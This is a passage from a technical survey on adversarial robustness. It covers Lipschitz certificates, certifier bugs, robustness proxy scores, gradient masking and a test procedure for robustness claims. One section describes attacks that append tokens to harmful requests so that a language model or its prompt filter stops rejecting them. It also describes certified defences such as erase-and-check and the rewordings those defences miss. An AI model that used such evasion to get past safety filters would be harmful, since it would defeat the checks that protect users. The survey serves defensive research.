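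Norms are also useful for changes other than pixel noise. A small rotation changes many pixels by large amounts, so no useful limit on pixel changes covers it. But researchers can describe a rotation by its angle, limit that angle, and prove that no rotation within the limit changes the model's answer. Mangal and colleagues therefore call $\ell_p$ robustness the bedrock of other kinds. They cite work linking it to better recognition of unfamiliar inputs, better transfer learning and more interpretable predictions. They add that in vision-based control systems, more robust networks can support stronger safety proofs for the whole system.

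Finally, they dispute that accuracy, robustness and provability must conflict. If inputs of different classes are at least $2\epsilon$ apart, there is a function that classifies every input correctly, is robust at limit $\epsilon$, and has an exact distance to the decision boundary of

$$\frac{\text{margin}}{K},$$

where $K$ is its global Lipschitz constant. For this function, a simple division gives the true minimum distortion, so nothing is lost to loose bounds. Developers can compute $K$ once, before deployment, which makes it practical to certify every prediction as it is made.

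Mangal and colleagues object to an earlier theorem because the classes in its task overlap, so two nearly identical inputs can have different correct answers. Tramèr and Boneh's theorem uses a very similar task with the same overlap, so it doesn't show that a trade-off between norms is inevitable for well-separated classes. The losses measured on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet don't depend on the theorem, though.

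### Objections to that case

Meeting a minimum requirement more fully doesn't imply progress on anything else, as the networks trained beyond 4/255 show. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge the common complaint that the norm-bounded threat model is both too weak and too strong. Real attackers don't limit themselves to invisible noise, and many can't control every pixel. For example, an attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign can change one part of the image far more than the model allows, but has far less control over the rest than it assumes.

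Training may also be unable to find the function with perfect certificates. The theorem proves only that the function exists, and Mangal and colleagues note that approximating it takes a larger network than robustness alone would. They also concede that few developers use certified defences. That was in 2023, but certified accuracies for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 have hardly changed since.

Certifying each prediction makes a new attack possible. If a system refuses to answer whenever it cannot certify a prediction, an attacker can make it useless by sending inputs that are hard to certify. Mangal and colleagues mention this risk in a footnote.

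The certifier's code may also be faulty. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes three exploitable flaws in a certifier published by Leino and colleagues. One was a mistake in calculating Lipschitz constants for networks with small weights. An attacker who shared a network with suitable starting weights could use it to make the certifier approve inputs that weren't robust, even after the victim had trained the network further for robustness. Another came from rounding. The paper's own certifier has a formal proof that rules out all three flaws. A certificate can therefore rule out attacks that make small changes to an input, but only if the software implements the mathematics correctly.

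### Certificates for prompts

Language models have no natural equivalent of a small pixel change. Attackers often add text to a harmful request so that the model, or a filter that screens its prompts, no longer rejects it. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) proposes erase-and-check, a procedure with a certificate against such additions. It removes up to $d$ tokens (words or pieces of words) in every permitted way and runs a safety filter on the full prompt and each shortened version. If the filter flags any of them, the procedure treats the prompt as harmful.

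If an attacker has added at most $d$ tokens, one of the shortened versions is the original request, and a filter that recognises the original will flag it. The certificate therefore can't be better than the filter. If the filter recognises 90% of harmful requests on their own, the guarantee covers only those 90%.

Running time is the main limitation. If the additions can only come at the end, a limit of 20 tokens requires 21 checks. If they can be anywhere in a prompt of 100 tokens, even a limit of three tokens requires 166,751 checks. More checks also mean more false alarms. If each check had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless text, 21 checks would block 19% of harmless prompts. In the paper, accuracy on safe prompts falls as the erase length grows, especially when Llama 2 is the filter.

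Smoothing can give a similar guarantee for replaced words. Suppose a filter votes on many random copies of a prompt, and each copy has a 10% chance of keeping any given word. If an attacker replaces five words, about 59% of the copies ($0.9^5$) contain none of them. The attack can't affect those copies, so the share of votes for "harmful" can fall by at most 41 points. A request that got 95% of the votes before the attack keeps at least 54% and still counts as harmful. But the filter has to recognise a harmful request from about a tenth of its words. If the copies kept half the words, the share could fall by 97 points and there would be no guarantee.

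Both certificates assume a limit on how many words the attacker adds or replaces, but not on the meaning of the resulting prompt. They therefore don't cover an attacker who rewrites the whole request in different words, just as an $\ell_\infty$ certificate doesn't cover fog. The guarantee also covers only whether the filter flags the prompt, not what the model would write if the filter let it through.

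## How to test whether a gain carries over

There are two ways to test a robustness score. A ranking study checks whether trained networks with better scores also resist attacks better. An intervention study changes a network to raise its score, then compares how well it resists attacks before and after the change. Ranking studies take less work because public collections already contain many trained networks. But a developer who trains or prunes a network to raise its score needs to know how that intervention affects its resistance to attacks.

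### Ranking and intervention

Ranking studies often report Spearman's rank correlation. For $n$ networks it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between network $i$'s rank by score and its rank by robustness. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1. Here are four invented networks:

| Network | Training | Score | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
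| A | Ordinary | 0.2 | 2% |
| B | Ordinary | 0.3 | 5% |
| C | Adversarial | 0.5 | 45% |
| D | Adversarial | 0.6 | 40% |

The two rankings differ only in the order of C and D. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so $\rho=1-12/60=0.8$. Kendall's $\tau$, another common measure, counts pairs. Five of the six are in the same order in both rankings and one is not, so $\tau=(5-1)/6=0.67$.

Now a developer retrains C with a penalty that raises its score from 0.5 to 0.7, and its robust accuracy falls from 45% to 41%. The networks now rank A, B, D, C by both score and robust accuracy, so the correlation rises to 1. Training C for a higher score made it easier to fool, even though the score now ranks these networks more accurately.

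The correlation is high mainly because adversarial training raises both the score and robustness, which separates C and D from A and B. A developer who raises the score in some other way can't assume that robustness will also rise, because many scores can improve without any change in minimum distortion.

### Two scores that rank networks well

In *GREAT Score*, Li, Chen and Ho (2023) propose a score that needs neither attacks nor gradients. An image generator supplies 500 pictures of known classes. For each picture, the program takes the network's output for the correct class, a number between 0 and 1, and subtracts the highest output for any other class. It replaces negative results with zero and multiplies each result by $\sqrt{\pi/2}$, or about 1.25. The GREAT Score is the average over all the pictures. Computing it was 800 to 2,000 times faster than running AutoAttack on the same images.

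For five ImageNet networks, the GREAT Score's rankings had a rank correlation of 0.8 with those of RobustBench, a public benchmark that orders networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. AutoAttack, run on the generated images, had a correlation of only 0.6. This advantage is fragile because AutoAttack left one network with 30.4% accuracy and another with 30.6%, a difference of one image in 500. If these two networks had been in the opposite order, AutoAttack's correlation would also have been 0.8. With only five networks, a random order has a correlation of 0.8 or more about 7% of the time.

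For 17 CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation between GREAT Score and RobustBench accuracy was 0.66. One network with 74.5% accuracy on RobustBench had a GREAT Score of 0.124, while another with 66.4% had 0.275. Part of the disagreement comes from the benchmark, since AutoAttack's ranking changes slightly with the radius. Its rankings at $\ell_2$ radii of 0.3 and 0.7 had a correlation of 0.95.

The GREAT Score is a proxy score. Li, Chen and Ho describe it as a certified lower bound on the average minimum distortion of the generated images, but that can't hold for every classifier. Suppose a network's outputs are 0.9 for the correct class and 0.5 for the closest rival, which gives a GREAT Score of 0.50. Doubling the raw class scores changes no prediction and no minimum distortion. But if the outputs come from separate sigmoids, it raises 0.9 to 0.988 and leaves 0.5 unchanged, so the GREAT Score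 rises to 0.61. With softmax outputs, multiplying the raw class scores by a large enough factor pushes the GREAT Score of every correctly classified image close to 1.25, even if an adversarial example lies at a distance of 0.1.

To calibrate the score, the researchers ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on the generated images, then searched for the temperature (a rescaling of the networks' outputs) that made the score's ranking agree best with the attack's. The correlation with RobustBench rose from 0.66 to 0.90. All 17 scores also rose, one of them from 0.124 to 1.116, although the networks hadn't changed. A calibrated score depends on an attack, and the 0.90 was measured on the same 17 networks used to tune the temperature.

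*ROBY* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tests a different kind of score and includes an intervention. The score measures how a network arranges images just before its last layer. For each pair of classes, the researchers add the average distances of the images from their own class centres, then subtract the distance between the two centres. Lower values mean tighter and better separated classes. The researchers used ordinary training on ten networks of different designs for each of three datasets. The Pearson correlation, which measures how close two sets of numbers come to a straight line, was between 0.89 and 0.98 for ROBY and the success rate of PGD attacks.

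They then trained the same networks adversarially. Adversarial training targets robustness rather than the score, so it tests whether the score improves with a defence that usually works. ROBY improved in 29 of the 30 cases, but often by very little. On CIFAR-10 the average improvement was 0.019, while the scores of the undefended networks ranged from 0.21 to 0.63. MobileNetV2's score got worse, rising from 0.348 to 0.357. Going by ROBY, an undefended ResNet101 (0.209) is far more robust than an adversarially trained SqueezeNet (0.600). That is hard to believe, because strong attacks fool undefended CIFAR-10 networks on practically every image.

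### Holding the training method fixed

If adversarial training causes a correlation, the correlation should weaken among networks that share a training method. Kim, Park and colleagues tested this on 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks in *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (2023). They varied eight settings, including network design, batch size and the use of extra data. The training methods were ordinary training, standard adversarial training and two variants of it, TRADES and MART. They computed more than 20 measures on the training images and tested the networks with ten PGD steps at 8/255.

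They mainly studied the gap between accuracy under attack on training images and on test images. A small gap doesn't imply a robust network, because a network that PGD fools on every image has no gap. They also report Kendall's $\tau$ between each measure and test accuracy under PGD, which matters more to a developer. The last column of the table gives the average and standard deviation over the four training methods.

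| Measure on training images | All networks | Training method fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of noise in the weights, under PGD | 0.61 | 0.29 ± 0.57 |
| Average margin under PGD | 0.60 | 0.54 ± 0.20 |
| Inverse margin under PGD | 0.61 | 0.64 ± 0.04 |
| Estimated local Lipschitz constant | −0.40 | −0.45 ± 0.15 |
| Size of the input gradient | −0.17 | −0.13 ± 0.11 |
| Product of the layers' spectral norms | −0.15 | −0.08 ± 0.10 |

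The clearest failure is the measure based on how much random noise the weights can take before errors become much more common. Its correlation halved once the training method was fixed. The correlation averaged 0.29 across the four methods with a standard deviation of 0.57, so it must have been negative for at least one of them. Kim and colleagues explain that the measure mostly separates robust networks from non-robust ones, so it helps little in choosing between two robust networks.

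The product of spectral norms, which is similar to the bounds that some pruning studies try to lower, was almost useless both across and within training methods. The estimated local Lipschitz constant did better, and its correlation held within training methods.

Comparing only networks trained the same way can also reveal a correlation. Boundary thickness measures how gradually a network's answer changes as the input moves toward an adversarial example. It had almost no correlation with the gap across all networks ($\tau=-0.02$), but a strong one among networks with standard adversarial training. The earlier study that recommended boundary thickness had used only networks trained that way.

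The inverse margin held up best, but it would be a poor training target. It is $1/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ is the margin that 10% of the attacked training images fall below. Because $\gamma$ is squared, the measure rises as $\gamma$ approaches zero from either side. A network that is confidently wrong on those images may have $\gamma=-0.9$ and a measure of 1.2, while a fairly robust one may have $\gamma=-0.1$ and a measure of 100, so the measure ranks these two correctly. But an even better network with $\gamma=0.5$ has a measure of only 4, and a developer could raise it to 100 by shrinking the margin to 0.1.

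Even a sensible measure may be useful only up to a point. The networks with the highest test accuracy under PGD had an average loss between 0.5 and 1.0 on attacked training images. Networks with a lower loss had larger gaps and did worse on test images.

These results rest on a fairly weak attack. Kim and colleagues estimated that running the stronger AutoAttack would have taken at least a year on six graphics processors. They instead compared the two attacks on 30 public networks, and the attacks gave nearly the same gaps for all but two. The study also only ranks measures, so even a correlation that holds when the training method is fixed doesn't prove that raising the measure helps.

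Researchers have had a similar problem predicting ordinary accuracy. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures meant to predict how well a network does on new images. None worked in every setting, and average correlations had hidden the failures. *Position* (2025) adds that a good measure should stay nearly the same when a small change in training barely affects performance, and recommends testing for this.

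Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether networks that process images more like humans and other primates are harder to fool. They attacked 118 networks with AutoAttack at three radii. Average similarity to recordings from the visual cortex explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy, and similarity to human behaviour explained 7%. A few of their 106 individual benchmarks, mainly about texture and shape, explained much more. But with so many benchmarks, some will correlate well by chance, so these few need testing on other networks.

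The researchers also left out seven networks, all of a biologically inspired design called VOne, because AutoAttack could not run on them. They suspect that masked gradients had made this design look more robust than it was. Leaving out such networks can make a score's ranking look more accurate than it is, because the score is most likely to be wrong about them.

### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

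A study can also go wrong if it measures robustness by accuracy under attack and that accuracy is too high. *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2019) tested several defences with two 30-step attacks under the same $\ell_\infty$ limit. The PGD attack used the cross-entropy loss, while the C&W attack used the difference between raw class scores, as Carlini and Wagner's attack does.

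| Data and defence | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under C&W |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, defensive distillation | 97.1% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, gradient inhibition | 97.8% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 92.3% | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-10, defensive distillation | 72.3% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, gradient inhibition | 79.7% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 45.7% | 12.5% |

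With PGD alone, the two broken defences would have ranked above adversarial training on both small datasets. Yu and colleagues also proposed their own score, based on the largest change in a network's output that gradient ascent can find. The broken defences correctly scored about as low as no defence. But an adversarially trained ConvNet scored better than a ResNet18 (183 against 163), although the ResNet18 kept about 4 points more accuracy under both attacks.

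Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, looked for a way to measure, with little compute, how badly a network's gradients mislead an attacker. Two metrics worked best, and both use cosine similarity, which is 1 for two changes in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. One metric compares the change that FGSM makes in a single step with the change PGD finds in ten. The other compares PGD's changes after successive steps. The directions agree if the gradient at the image is a good guide for the attack.

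The similarity between FGSM and PGD was 0.72 for a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD at 8/255, and 0.07 after catastrophic overfitting. Nine published defences without signs of masking had similarities between 0.65 and 0.77. Two others, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter, had similarities of 0.45 and 0.48. Their accuracy was 73.5% and 67.5% under PGD but only 39% under AutoAttack.

Gomes also used a checklist of warning signs:

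- An attack without access to gradients does better than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Allowing larger changes barely lowers accuracy.
- Accuracy under a single-step attack is far above accuracy under the strongest attack.

A defence can mask its gradients without showing every sign of it. Against Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter, the gradient-free attack was at most half a point better than PGD at 8/255. The unlimited attack failed on 4% of images for Adversarial Interpolation but on none for Feature Scatter.

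A network can also have gradients close to those of a robust network without having most of the robustness. One network in this study had a penalty on the gradients of its outputs. It came close to the PGD-trained network in the size of its loss gradient (0.025 against 0.020), the similarity between FGSM and PGD (0.67 against 0.72) and clean accuracy (63.5% against 66.0%). But its accuracy under AutoAttack was 10%, compared with 27.5% for the PGD-trained network. Each figure comes from about 200 images, but the difference under AutoAttack is too large to be chance.

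Standard attacks can fail for reasons specific to one defence, so evaluators also build adaptive attacks, which use knowledge of how the defence works. The evaluator identifies what could stop the standard attack and changes the attack to get around it. If the cross-entropy gradient vanishes, the attack can use raw class scores, as C&W does. If a rounding step blocks the gradient, the attack can treat the step as if it did nothing. If the defence adds random noise, the attack can average gradients over many draws. If training flattened the network only at the images, the attack can start some distance away from them.

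An adaptive attack still gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019), a new attack lowered this limit by more than 22 points compared with PGD on an adversarially trained MNIST network. A difference that large could reverse most comparisons between two defences.

### A test procedure

A test of whether a higher score brings more resistance should be an intervention with a control. Each of these steps catches a different error:

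1. Train a matched control. It should have the same design, size, data and training time, without the penalty or pruning rule that raises the score. Tune both networks until their clean accuracies agree to within about half a point. For a pruned network, the control can be one of the same size with weights removed at random. This catches gains that come from longer training or extra data, and differences that come only from clean accuracy.
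2. Train both versions with at least five random seeds, and report the spread as well as the average. A single lucky run can otherwise look like an improvement.
3. Keep some attacks out of the tuning. Choose every setting, including how much to prune, with one attack on held-out training images. Then run the other attacks once on the test images. This catches networks that have adapted to the tuning attack, which may explain part of what AutoAttack took off the claims for pruned networks.
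4. Adapt an attack to the defence, and spend as much effort on attacking the control. This catches gradient masking. If only the new network faces the stronger attack, the comparison favours the control.
5. Report certified accuracy and accuracy under the strongest attacks at several radii, on the same images. Reporting both limits catches gains that come only from easier proofs. Using several radii catches a gain at one attack size that hides a loss at another.
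6. Report easy and hard inputs separately, because an average can hide a sacrifice of the hard ones. A third network should decide which images count as easy. If the control decided, some images would count as hard only because the control happened to do badly on them, and the new network would seem to improve on them by chance.
7. Run at least one attack outside the threat model, such as fog or a change in another norm. This catches networks that have become more specialised in resisting one kind of change at the expense of others.

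Training with several penalty strengths also helps. If the certification score keeps rising while resistance to attacks levels off or falls, the penalty is too strong.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer adds a penalty that raises certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new networks average 69.9% clean accuracy and the controls 70.2%, over five seeds each and 10,000 test images. These invented results give certified accuracy and then accuracy under all attacks combined:

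| Radius | Control, certified | Control, attacked | New, certified | New, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 31.0% | 60.4% | 51.5% | 59.1% |
| 4/255 | 12.2% | 47.9% | 38.0% | 49.2% |
| 8/255 | 0.4% | 18.1% | 19.6% | 26.3% |

At 8/255, the new networks' certified accuracy is higher than the controls' accuracy under attack. If this holds for each of the five pairs, every new network is provably more robust than its control on these images.

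At 4/255, certified accuracy rose by 25.8 points, but the possible ranges of true robust accuracy for the old and new networks overlap, so the comparison depends on the attack results. The new networks led by 4.5 points under PGD, which the developer used for tuning, by 2.6 under AutoAttack, and by 1.3 under an adapted attack. Most of the lead under PGD therefore did not reflect greater resistance to attack. Under the adapted attack, the differences for the five pairs were 1.9, 0.6, 1.5, 2.2 and 0.3 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 to 2.3 for the average. The remaining gain is small but probably real. If the attacks missed few fragile images, the other 24.5 points of the certified gain arose because the new networks were easier to certify.

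That small gain is also uneven. A third network divides the test images into an easy half and a hard half. Accuracy under attack at 4/255 rose from 78.0% to 83.4% on the easy half but fell from 17.8% to 15.0% on the hard half.

At 2/255, certified accuracy rose by 20.5 points, but accuracy under attack fell by 1.3 points on average and was lower in all five pairs. The new networks are probably slightly easier to fool with changes of this size. They were also less accurate against optimised fog, at 21% compared with 24%.

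If the engineer expects $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 8/255, the gain carries over and the new networks are the better choice. If the likely changes are no larger than 2/255, or include fog, the controls are probably harder to fool, and the new networks are worth choosing only if the engineer needs proofs.
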